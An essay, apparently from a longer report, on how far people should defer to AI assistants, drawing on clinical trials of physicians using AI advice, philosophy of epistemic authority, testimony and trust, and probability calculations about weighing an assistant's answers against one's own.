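A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 of them worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions. The other received suggestions with serious errors planted by the researchers, and scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. The newsletter AI-Rx puts the error-free group's score at 84.9% and the other group's about 14 points lower, and attributes the difference to "AI exposure". But both groups could use ChatGPT, so the trial compared good advice with bad advice and can't show how the doctors would have done without AI.

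A trial with a mostly accurate AI found both benefit and harm from deferring to it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

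These physicians were fairly selective. They switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Whether they kept a correct answer depended heavily on the sources. Physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer nearly always kept their own, but those who thought that one did gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, unlike someone who types a question straight into an assistant.

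Doctors also fail to use good advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 American physicians cases that resembled real requests for a specialist's opinion. The physicians wrote better treatment plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out its appropriate recommendations and still scored below several AI systems working alone. Some barely used it, and those who did use it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case. Adding all of its recommendations to their own plans would have raised their scores above the AI's. However, the scoring rewards completeness, so a doctor who left something out because the patient could do without it would have lost marks.

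The same work suggests why an AI's mistakes can be hard to catch. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems alone on these cases, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up. Readers can question a strange recommendation, but they need to know the subject to notice that one is missing. The assistant that approved ibuprofen without asking about other tablets made this kind of error.

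Earlier trials also found that a capable AI doesn't automatically make doctors better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. Clinicians have also deferred to bad advice. Their diagnostic accuracy fell when researchers gave them systematically biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

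### Why older studies found people avoiding algorithms

Before AI assistants existed, psychologists often worried that people trusted algorithms too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion*. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, even those who had seen it beat a human forecaster, were less willing to use it than people who had not watched it. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*. People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

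Both findings can hold because the circumstances differed. Dietvorst and his colleagues studied how people behave after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and her colleagues mostly studied people who had seen none. Logg's team also compared advice from an algorithm with advice from another person, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when people could choose their own judgement instead or were experts themselves. This may partly explain why the doctors in Wu and colleagues' trial disregarded so much good advice.

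Someone who uses an AI assistant is usually in the second situation. A forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome, but most answers about medicines or history never visibly fail, so users rarely see the errors that would make them averse. The experiments with chatbots fit this explanation fairly well. Without feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants stayed confident however often the chatbot was wrong. With feedback and payment, they rejected more of its wrong answers but did not turn against it altogether, perhaps because they could check each answer. Aversion seems more likely when people know that a system makes mistakes but can't tell which answers contain them.

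Even so, the amount of deference is surprising. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people who receive advice from others typically move only about a third of the way towards it, even when moving further would make them more accurate. Their participants often dropped their own view completely. The comparison is loose, because people can move partway towards a numerical estimate but not towards an answer such as the colour of a football shirt.

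### Whether deferring is just a sensible habit

Most of these experiments made the AI wrong far more often than a current assistant usually is. Someone whose assistant has been right nineteen times out of twenty has good reason to accept its next answer, and an experiment that secretly lowers the AI's accuracy will make that sensible habit look foolish. Shaw and Nave accept part of this, and say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

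The objection is stronger than they acknowledge, as their own results show. Let *p* be the share of problems on which the chatbot is right. Using the figures from their first experiment, the average accuracy of people with access to it would be:

accuracy with the chatbot = 71.0 × *p* + 31.5 × (1 − *p*)

People would get more problems right with the chatbot than the 45.8% they managed alone whenever its accuracy, *p*, is above about 36%. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get 67% right, a large improvement, even though they would catch few of its mistakes.

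The calculation assumes that people would treat a reliable chatbot as they treated this one, which they might not. Wu and colleagues warn that an accurate system can make errors harder to catch, because people trust it and check less. The calculation also assumes that all mistakes do equal harm. If a mistake that the chatbot caused did ten times as much harm as one that it prevented, it would have to be right 85% of the time to prevent as much harm as it caused. For someone who takes ramipril and a diuretic, wrongly believing that ibuprofen is safe could lead to kidney injury, while wrongly avoiding it would mean treating a sore back with a different painkiller.

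Researchers also have a good reason to make the AI wrong so often. Palod and colleagues explain that if an AI is nearly always right, people who accept every answer do very well, and the experimenter can't distinguish them from people who judge each answer. An experiment with many wrong answers can estimate how people respond to a mistake, but not how often they will encounter one. If an assistant gets 5 medicine questions in 100 wrong and people follow 80% of its wrong answers, it misleads them 4 times in 100. The 80% alone would make assistants seem much more harmful than they are.

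The gap between how often people follow an AI's right answers and how often they follow its wrong ones is more informative than either rate alone. The gap is zero for someone who always defers, however accurate the AI is.

| Experiment | How often the AI was right | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half the time | 92.7% | 79.8% |
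| Shaw and Nave, with pay and feedback | About half the time | 92.2% | 57.7% |
| Palod and colleagues, answer only | Half the time | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Palod and colleagues, with full reasoning text | Half the time | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Chanda and colleagues, physicians | 87.5% of the time | 64.3% | 35.4% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Shaw and Nave's rates cover problems on which people opened the chat, and Palod and colleagues' rates cover judgements that an answer was correct. The physicians' rates cover only cases in which following the AI could turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, which probably lowers both rates. Even so, the physicians' gap of 29 points is much larger than the 13-point gap in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Pay and feedback widened that gap to about 35 points on problems people could check for themselves.

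The physicians' results also support the objection. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of the physicians' decisions, so copying every answer would have raised their score to that level from 82.6%. But they would also have abandoned 48 correct answers instead of 23. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much worse it is to talk a doctor out of a correct treatment than to leave a mistake uncorrected, which a multiple-choice test can't measure.

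Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If an assistant were wrong 5% of the time, a participant who answered 20 questions would see one mistake on average, so researchers would need thousands of participants, or weeks of ordinary use, to learn much about how people respond to mistakes.

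## Deciding whether an AI system can be an authority or be trusted

People defer to AI assistants without first settling whether an assistant is the kind of thing that can deserve deference. Philosophers disagree about whether a program can have authority if it has no beliefs and nobody can hold it responsible. They also disagree about whether a wrong answer can betray a user's trust or only disappoint the user. Both disputes affect what a company can honestly claim about its product.

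### What makes a source an authority

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, builds a definition in stages. The simplest account makes authority a matter of opinion: a source is an authority for you if you believe it is much better placed than you on some subject. On this account, a quack is an authority for anyone who believes in him. A purely factual account requires only that the source really is much better placed. Every pharmacist in the country would then be an authority for the person with the bad back, including all those the person has never heard of. Jäger combines the two accounts and adds that the source must be of some use. In slightly simplified form:

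> A source is an epistemic authority for a person, in a subject, at a time and for a particular goal, if and only if the person correctly believes that the source is able and prepared to help them reach that goal, and that it is able to help because it is in a substantially better position than they are.

Authority is relative because it is defined as authority "for a person". A grandmother who is not a biologist can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe. Expertise is not relative in this way. On the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account, which Jäger discusses, an expert has a very substantial number of true beliefs about a subject, and has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people. An expert who cannot explain anything to a patient may not be an authority for that patient, and an AI assistant could be an authority for someone without being an expert.

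"Substantially" excludes narrow advantages. Jäger says we would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The time matters because authority can lapse. If a sensible doctor suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority. An assistant's authority could lapse less visibly, because its maker can replace the model overnight. The goal matters too, because a source may be good at giving correct answers but poor at helping people understand them.

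The assistant in the painkiller example meets only part of this definition. It presumably had much better information than the user about what ibuprofen does. But the user's goal was to learn whether ibuprofen was safe with their own tablets, and only they knew which tablets those were. The assistant could not help them reach that goal without this information, so they were mistaken to treat it as an authority on this question, though it might have become one if it had asked which tablets they were taking.

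### Whether reliability is enough

Jäger mostly has people in mind. He accepts that we also speak of instruments having authority, but thinks their authority arguably comes from the people who made them. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands its subject. Many philosophers doubt that a language model can do either, because they think it has no beliefs.

*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes three possible responses identified by the philosopher Rico Hauswald: deny that models are authorities, accept that they have mental states after all, or change the account of authority. Hauswald chooses the third. On his view, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to base beliefs on. The outputs are suitable for this if they reliably match the truth, whether or not the model believes anything.

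Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends a similar view by comparing some AI systems to human experts. These systems already give useful advice, are more accurate than specialists in certain fields, and often reach conclusions in ways laypeople cannot follow. Lange also argues that, because such systems intuitively serve as authorities already, we should reject theories that require an authority to have beliefs. This argument is weak because a system can easily serve as an authority without deserving to. Shaw and Nave's participants, for example, followed most of the wrong answers from a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. The argument from accuracy is much better. If a system answered drug-interaction questions correctly far more often than pharmacists did, its lack of beliefs would be a poor reason to ignore it.

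Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's account is far too broad. It would make tree rings an authority on a tree's age, because they reliably show it. Jäger's requirement that a source be prepared to help could avoid this objection, because tree rings, unlike an assistant, do not adapt to anyone's question. Lange takes "prepared" to mean willing, which might again require the source to have mental states. But it could also mean only that the system's design makes it respond to what a person needs to know, which the assistant that never asked about the tablets did not do.

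A harder problem is deciding what the system must be reliable at. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of everyday medicine questions right, but only 60% of questions about combining particular drugs. It could be an authority on medicines in general but not on drug combinations. Lange points out that incoherence or hesitation can show people when a human expert is wrong, and argues that AI systems lack such signs. Assistants do now express doubt, but this helps only if they do so more often when they are wrong. A company that claims its system is an authority because it is reliable therefore needs accuracy figures for each kind of question, not just an overall score.

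### Whether an authority must understand and answer for what it says

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that high accuracy does not make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through a thinker's intellectual abilities and character. In their view, an expert must understand the subject and show intellectual abilities that AI systems do not. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, their conclusion covers language models, which can hold only "weak authority in certain contexts".

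Understanding a subject means, roughly, grasping how its parts fit together. It matters in the painkiller example because no leaflet describes every patient. A pharmacist who understands how ibuprofen can reduce blood flow to the kidneys can see why dehydration would add to the danger, even if the leaflet doesn't mention it. An assistant can produce the same explanation whether or not it grasps the reasons. For the patient, understanding is valuable largely because it helps a source handle unusual cases, and a company can test how well an assistant handles them. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* takes the stricter view that authority in medicine also rests on theory and on the practice of justifying decisions. It also reports London's opposing argument that, in some cases, reliable performance matters more than knowing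 how a system works.

Ferrario and colleagues do allow one route to expertise, in which a person successfully makes an AI system their own and the two together can form a "hybrid" expert and authority. A pharmacist who uses an assistant to check for drug interactions, and can tell a serious one from a trivial one, might qualify, but the person with the bad back only copied a conclusion. Stronger claims about the same model might therefore be justified in a product for pharmacists than in one for the public.

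One of Mizrahi's two arguments against AI authorities is that language models are "bullshit machines". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described bullshit as talk that shows no concern for whether it is true. Mizrahi argues that if models produce bullshit, their outputs do not merit the respect due to an authority. In the title of a reply published in early 2026 in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. The question is fair, because people sensibly act on the readings of a blood-pressure monitor, which has no concern for truth either.

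Mizrahi's argument from responsibility is harder to dismiss. Mizrahi thinks an authority must take responsibility for its outputs and answer for them, which models cannot do. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only if someone accepts responsibility for them. The pharmacist who refused to sell Evelyn ibuprofen could have lost their professional registration over a serious mistake, but the assistant will lose nothing if the person with the bad back ends up in hospital.

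Responsibility gives professionals a reason to take care and gives patients someone to complain to. Testing can partly replace the first benefit. Suppose a model's maker has gone out of business, but a hospital tests the model on 10,000 drug questions and finds that 99% of its answers are correct. A doctor would surely have good reason to believe its answer to another question of the same kind. Sparrow and colleagues could reply that the hospital accepts responsibility when it vouches for the model. Perhaps it does, but then their argument allows people to rely on AI answers as long as a person or institution takes responsibility for them, as a publisher does for a printed table of drug interactions.

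In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) take a middle position in response to a paper by Boisseau that attacks the analogy between AI and human experts. They argue that someone who uses the analogy need only claim that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other.

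This describes an assistant quite well. Its maker can measure its errors before release, as with a blood-pressure monitor, but an assistant also selects which facts to present and can respond when someone adds, "But I also take ramipril." Its maker should therefore measure error rates and also examine whole conversations for questions the assistant should have asked.

### Whether an AI answer is testimony

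When the pharmacist told Evelyn that ibuprofen might raise her blood pressure, she learned it through *testimony*, philosophers' term for one person telling another something. Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate. Bell presumes, at least for now, that AI systems have no genuine mental states and so can't intend to communicate.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that, because of this lack of intentions, a model's sentences have no literal meaning. But they accept that people can still use those sentences to gain true beliefs and even knowledge. If they are right, the person with the bad back could have learned something from a better answer, but not by taking anyone's word for it.

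Other philosophers have looked for new terms. Ori Freiman uses "AI-testimony" for an output that states or implies a claim, that no human directly helped to deliver, and that seems to people much like human testimony. Bell thinks this definition can exclude cases that should count. For example, a student gets several models to write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and submits the best one. The professor realises that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student picked the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony.

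Bell prefers to keep the existing vocabulary and treat an AI system *as if* it were a testifier, unless the differences matter to the question. This works well for choosing between two assistants, since track record and bias matter for machines as they do for people. It works less well for judging whether a speaker was sincere or whom to resent, since, according to Bell, AI systems lack the human properties of being sincere and being a genuine target of resentment.

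Testimony and instrument readings differ in practice in who has to check them. Jäger describes a view on which telling people something means offering them an assurance, as if to add "Take my word for it!" The speaker then takes on the burden of checking, and listeners can refer any challenge back to the speaker. The view is controversial, but it fits Evelyn's case. If someone asked why she bought paracetamol, she could reply that the pharmacist had recommended it. An instrument reading comes with no such assurance, so people who act on it need some reason to think that the instrument works for this kind of measurement, either from their own experience or from someone who has tested it.

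If the ibuprofen answer was only an instrument reading, the person had little reason to rely on it, because they did not know how often the assistant got such questions right. But the answer looked like an assertion, and Lack and colleagues point to a conversational norm that people should assert only what they believe or have enough evidence for. A reader who applies this norm to generated text assumes that someone has vouched for it, when nobody has. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) contrasts informants with mere sources, such as thermometers. We challenge informants, accept their retractions and get frustrated when they are evasive, but we don't argue with a thermometer or accept its corrections. People treat assistants as they treat informants, but this doesn't establish that assistants are informants.

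The text is still connected to real testimony, since doctors and patients wrote much of what a model learns from. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits the products of testimony without the standing of someone who testifies. It also predicts that models preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources or the facts that would undermine a claim. In the painkiller example, a model might keep the general reassurance but lose the exception for people who take a diuretic and the name of whoever warned about it.

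### Who could betray the user

In her 1986 article "Trust and Antitrust", the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance on the grounds that breaking trust can amount to betrayal, not just disappointment. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If he sleeps in one day, he disappoints them but does not betray them. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill and accepting the vulnerability that comes with it.

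On this account, the person with the bad back cannot properly trust the model unless it has goodwill, and most philosophers would say it has none. The person might still feel betrayed by a harmful answer, but it would make more sense to feel betrayed by the company. If its staff knew that the assistant often approved painkillers without asking about other medicines, and released it anyway, they would have shown indifference to people who depended on them.

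Katherine Hawley's 2014 article "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" bases trust on commitment instead of goodwill. On her account, we trust people to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. If they have no commitment, neither attitude is appropriate. For example, pharmacists' jobs commit them to looking out for dangerous drug combinations, whether or not they feel goodwill towards the customer.

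In Hawley's account, commitments can be implicit and even unwanted, so a company could make one through its advertising or design. If it promotes an assistant as a health companion but states in its terms of use that the answers are not medical advice, it has arguably still committed itself to taking some care over health questions, however a court would interpret the terms. A pharmacy chain that put the same assistant on its own website would make a further commitment.

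The model could betray someone only if it could have commitments of its own. The company could betray users by breaking an explicit or implied commitment. If the company tests the assistant carefully and describes its limits honestly, but the assistant still fails on a very rare combination of drugs, a user has reason to be disappointed but not to feel betrayed.

### Trust for the right reasons

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, says that institutions should become more trustworthy and give people evidence that helps them decide whom to trust. By trustworthy she means competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She argues that more trust is the wrong aim, because trusting the untrustworthy does harm. Companies and governments often say they want people to trust AI more, but on her view a campaign that encouraged the person with the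 bad back to believe health answers would not help that person. The assistant would need to start asking about tablets, and the person would need some way to tell that it had improved.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in a way that researchers can test, as trust that a machine will keep to a particular *contract*, a legal or social agreement about how it should behave at a given task. This trust is *warranted* if the machine's trustworthiness causes it.

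One way to check whether trust is warranted is to vary how trustworthy the machine is and see whether people's trust changes. Suppose one version of an assistant asks which tablets someone takes and checks for interactions, while another skips both steps but has the same layout and confident tone. If people trust both versions equally, their trust in the careful version is unwarranted even though that version deserves it, because its trustworthiness isn't what causes their trust.

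*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) presents the definition with a simple grid of warranted and unwarranted trust and distrust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes clear that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, although a reader could easily take the grid to mean that any trust in a good system is warranted. For example, someone who believes a reliable assistant because they recognise its logo will often form true beliefs, but will probably keep believing it after an update makes it worse. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* raises the same concern about professionals, who should have good grounds for thinking a system trustworthy before they use its predictions to treat patients.

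Warranted trust, in this sense, is closer to well-founded reliance than to trust as Baier or Hawley understood it, because it does not require anyone who could betray the user. A model can fail to meet a contract much as a lift can fail a safety inspection. This concept is more useful than theirs for testing a product, but it cannot settle whether an injured user has been wronged.

### Tool, reference work or adviser

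A company can release an assistant without settling these disputes, but it still has to decide how to present the assistant. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2026) set aside whether AI systems have real beliefs. They want trust to depend on demonstrable competence, intellectually virtuous behaviour and falsifiability, which roughly means that people can test claims and show them to be wrong. How far a product must go to meet these standards depends on what the company presents it as.

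The company commits to the least when it presents the assistant as a tool. A tool should do a stated job under stated conditions, so the company needs to describe the job accurately and say how often the tool fails at it. A drug-interaction checker that takes the names of a person's tablets and lists their known problems with ibuprofen is a tool in this sense. An assistant that advises the person that a few days of ibuprofen is fine goes beyond this role, even if the small print calls it a tool.

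The maker of a reference work commits to reporting its sources accurately, keeping the information up to date and including important exceptions, but does not promise that it suits a particular reader. The assistant could have passed on the NHS advice to tell a doctor first. That would have been accurate whichever tablets the person took, but less useful to someone who could safely have taken a short course.

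An adviser recommends what a particular person should do. On Hawley's account, a company that offers this service plausibly commits itself to making sure that the assistant asks for relevant facts and refers people elsewhere when it cannot help. If the assistant failed to ask about tablets, the company would then be breaking a commitment, whereas in a reference work the same omission would only be a missing feature. The company would also need evidence that the assistant is reliable on questions about combining drugs, and it would need people who will answer for the assistant's mistakes.

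On Hauswald's view, an assistant with a good enough record could count as an authority in the areas where its maker had tested it. Mizrahi would still deny that it was an authority, and Ferrario and colleagues would deny that it was an expert. Flenady and Sparrow (2025) similarly argue in *Cut the bullshit* that generative AI systems in universities are neither tutors nor collaborators. A company can avoid much of this dispute by describing what its assistant does and how well it does it, without giving it a professional title.

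Many assistants switch between these roles within a single conversation, so a fixed label cannot tell users which one applies. The assistant has to make its role clear through its behaviour. Until it knows which tablets someone takes, it could report the NHS advice and ask what the tablets are. Once it knows, it could recommend a painkiller if the developer has tested the assistant on similar cases, and otherwise refer the person to a pharmacist.

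## Deciding how much weight an AI answer deserves

Suppose tests have shown that an assistant answers questions about medicines better than almost any member of the public. Someone who consults it may still have their own opinion. The person with the bad back, for instance, might remember that a doctor once told a relative to avoid ibuprofen. Philosophers who study human experts disagree about how much weight, if any, the person should give that memory once the expert has answered. Most of their arguments also apply to AI, though some need changing.

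### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

*Preemption* is the view that an authority's answer should replace your own reasons on the question. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes Zagzebski's comparison with a red light. Drivers who accept the law's authority still know they are late, but they do not weigh that or the price of a ticket against the light. Similarly, the person with the bad back would still remember the relative's story but give it no weight.

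Zagzebski recommends this only for the word of an authority. By one of the two tests Jäger quotes, you should take someone as an authority when you conscientiously judge that believing them is more likely to give you the truth than working it out yourself.

On the *total evidence view*, you should weigh an authority's answer together with your own reasons. Lackey thinks we should always treat experts like witnesses at a trial, who advise jurors but don't dictate the verdict. But Jäger and the philosopher Katherine Dormandy accept that preemption can be right, for example when you know nothing about the question and the authority is highly reliable.

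### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption is that you will be right more often if you follow the authority every time than if you weigh its answer against your own. If you make up your own mind first, then give the authority's answer some extra weight when the two of you differ, the extra weight will sometimes change your mind. In those cases you make mistakes only as often as the authority does. In the others you keep your own answer, along with your own higher rate of mistakes.

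Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. Someone who occasionally overrules a good source without being able to tell when it is wrong makes the same mistake.

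Lackey replies that the argument does not require anyone to discard their own reasons, because you would be right just as often if you kept them but always gave the authority's view more weight. She also thinks some policies work better than always following the authority, such as following it except when you are certain it is wrong.

Whether that policy works depends on how often you are right when you feel certain. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and you overrule it only on the fifth of questions where you feel certain. Your overall accuracy rises to 91.6% if you are right on 98% of those questions, but falls to 88% if you are right on only 80% of them. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives a reason for pessimism, citing psychological research in which people who lacked competence tended not to notice that they lacked it.

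### Objections to preemption, and whether AI makes them stronger

One objection is that preemption leads to uncritical deference. A layperson may have a good reason that the authority never considered. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough, changed the route and set off without explaining. Bocheński followed, but it is unclear from the story whether the instructor had considered his reasons.

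Lange argues that AI makes this worse, because an impressive record makes users more likely to assume that the system has already taken their reasons into account. This seems right, since the person with the bad back could easily have assumed that the assistant's answer allowed for their tablets.

Lackey objects that preemption can trap people in bad communities. Someone who grows up among white supremacists will probably choose authorities by the group's standards, and honest reflection will confirm the choice. Under preemption, they should then set aside their evidence against what those authorities teach. Jäger answers that a real authority must be better placed to know the truth, so the group's leaders never were authorities. He admits that this does not help the members, who can't tell that their leaders aren't real authorities.

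Lange thinks AI can entrench people more subtly because it also shapes what they see, often without their noticing. If a whole family uses the same assistant, its members can no longer correct each other's mistakes by comparing what they have learned, and this simpler problem may matter more.

Preemption may also leave people with weaker grounds for their beliefs. If you had good reasons and stop relying on them, your belief rests on less than before. Lackey adds that someone who later rejects the authority may find they never gathered any other evidence. Jäger worries about understanding. Good teachers want pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, and pupils can't do that if they simply drop the reasoning.

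Lange points out that many AI systems return a result without any reasons, so a doctor who defers to one sets aside medical reasons without getting any in return. Doctors who do this routinely could also lose the skill to notice when the system fails. The point about missing reasons applies more to a program that reads X-rays than to an assistant, which will explain its answer at any length. The explanation may not reflect how the assistant produced the answer, but a reader can still check it against the leaflet in the medicine packet.

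### A preemptionist's reply

Grundmann defends preemption by pointing out that a competent expert has normally already considered the layperson's evidence. A layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict counts it twice and moves away from the better-informed judgement. For example, someone might think ibuprofen must be fairly safe because supermarkets sell it. The fact that supermarkets sell it surely appears many times in an AI assistant's training text, so it is a poor reason to be even more confident in the assistant's reassuring answer.

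Grundmann argues that an expert's judgment preempts a layperson's reasons only if those reasons fall within the expert's field and the layperson has no reason to think that the expert lacks them. People can still reject most absurd advice by using the disagreement of other experts, contradictions in what the expert says, and knowledge from other fields. A patient of the doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills, for example, could reason that they would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them. Grundmann accepts that someone in an isolated community, with no other source of medical information, might rationally believe the doctor. He adds that, with a life at stake, they might need a second opinion first.

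Grundmann does not count absurdity alone against an expert, because true claims can also sound absurd. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet about 85% of people refuse to switch. In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, he goes further and suggests that the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking is partly to blame for distrust in experts.

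Hexsel also defends a narrower form of preemption, and argues that it does not leave people vulnerable to authorities who prey on them. These limits deal well with the painkiller example, where preemption never applied because the assistant had no information about which tablets the person took. This defense is weaker when the relevant facts appeared only in the assistant's training data. A doctor who has studied drug interactions will usually apply that knowledge to a patient, but a fact can appear in a model's training text without affecting a particular answer.

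### What your own opinion changes

A simple calculation shows what each side gets right. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. The user is right 70% of the time and the assistant 90%, and their errors are independent, meaning that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. They can disagree in two ways. The assistant is right and the user wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the reverse has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. So:

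chance that the assistant is right when they disagree = 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79%

chance that it is right when they agree = 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.03) ≈ 95%

The assistant's answer is more likely to be correct in both cases. The user's opinion affects how confident they should be, but it could change which answer they should accept only if they were more reliable than the assistant on that question.

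Someone who preempts would stay 90% confident in the assistant's answer whether or not they agreed with it. That confidence is correct on average, but it ignores disagreement, which is useful for deciding which answers to check. Over 100 questions, the user and the assistant would disagree on about 34, and those 34 would contain 7 of the assistant's 10 mistakes. Checking 34 answers at random would find only 3 or 4 mistakes.

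All this depends on the user's opinion being partly independent. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when one person's agreement with another adds evidence, and the same condition applies to a user's agreement with an assistant:

weight of agreement = chance of agreeing if the assistant is right ÷ chance of agreeing if it is wrong

In the example this weight is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, which raises the odds that the assistant is right from 9:1 to 21:1. If the user were equally likely to agree whether the assistant was right or wrong, the weight would be 1 and their opinion would add nothing. Grundmann has this situation in mind, where the expert has already made proper use of everything the layperson knows. Dormandy argues that combining the authority's reason with your own can be at least as good a guide to the truth as preempting. Her argument works only if your own reason still adds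 information once you know what the authority thinks.

The disagreement is therefore partly about facts that vary with the question. If a model invents someone's birthday, a friend of that person will probably notice the mistake. But Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers that people working alone often gave too, so a person's agreement with it was weak evidence that it was right.

### Asking a second source

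A second source as reliable as the assistant can affect how much weight an answer deserves much more than the user's own opinion does. In this table, the second source is also right 90% of the time, and all errors are independent.

| What the others think | Chance that the first assistant is right |
|---|---|
| No other opinion | 90% |
| The user agrees | 95% |
| The user disagrees | 79% |
| The second source agrees | 99% |
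| The second source disagrees | 50% |
| The user and the second source both disagree | 30% |

When the two sources disagree, they cancel out, so the user's own opinion decides the verdict. In the last row, the verdict reverses even though the user is no more reliable than before.

Two AI assistants are unlikely to be independent in this way. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Asking one follower, or a thousand, adds nothing to asking the guru. Even if followers copy the guru only 80% of the time, their agreement is still worthless as long as that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Assistants that learned from much the same text, or that search the same web pages, are probably somewhere between followers and independent experts.

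Suppose the second assistant repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, and each is still right 90% of the time overall. When they agree, the chance that they are right is only about 93%, not 99%. When they disagree, each still has a 50% chance of being right. It therefore makes sense to stop and check when similar assistants disagree, but their agreement is not much of a reason to act on an answer.

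Agreement among many people or programs doesn't add weight to an answer unless they are at least partly independent. Grundmann points out that 1,000 people who are each right slightly more than half the time could outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time, if they all worked out the answer independently and agreed. Their agreement would not outweigh the expert if they had all asked the same assistant.

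### When to withhold deference

Lange's rule tells users to defer by default to an AI system that has shown itself to be reliable, but to hold back or reconsider in any of these situations:

- The question is outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
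- The user has information that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but in practice it is close to Grundmann's limited preemption, which also allows for conflicting experts and missing information. The two differ mainly when none of the four situations applies. Grundmann's layperson then sets aside their own reasoning about medicine, while Lange's user still counts it as a further reason. The calculations support Lange's approach when the user's errors are at least partly independent of the system's, because it helps the user decide what to check.

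The rule depends on some information that users can't easily find. Someone asking about ibuprofen won't know whether anyone has tested the assistant on drug combinations unless the maker publishes the results. They may also never hear about an error that researchers have found repeatedly. They can more easily look for a source that contradicts the answer. Missing information is often the easiest problem to fix, and Lange suggests giving it to the system and asking for an updated answer.

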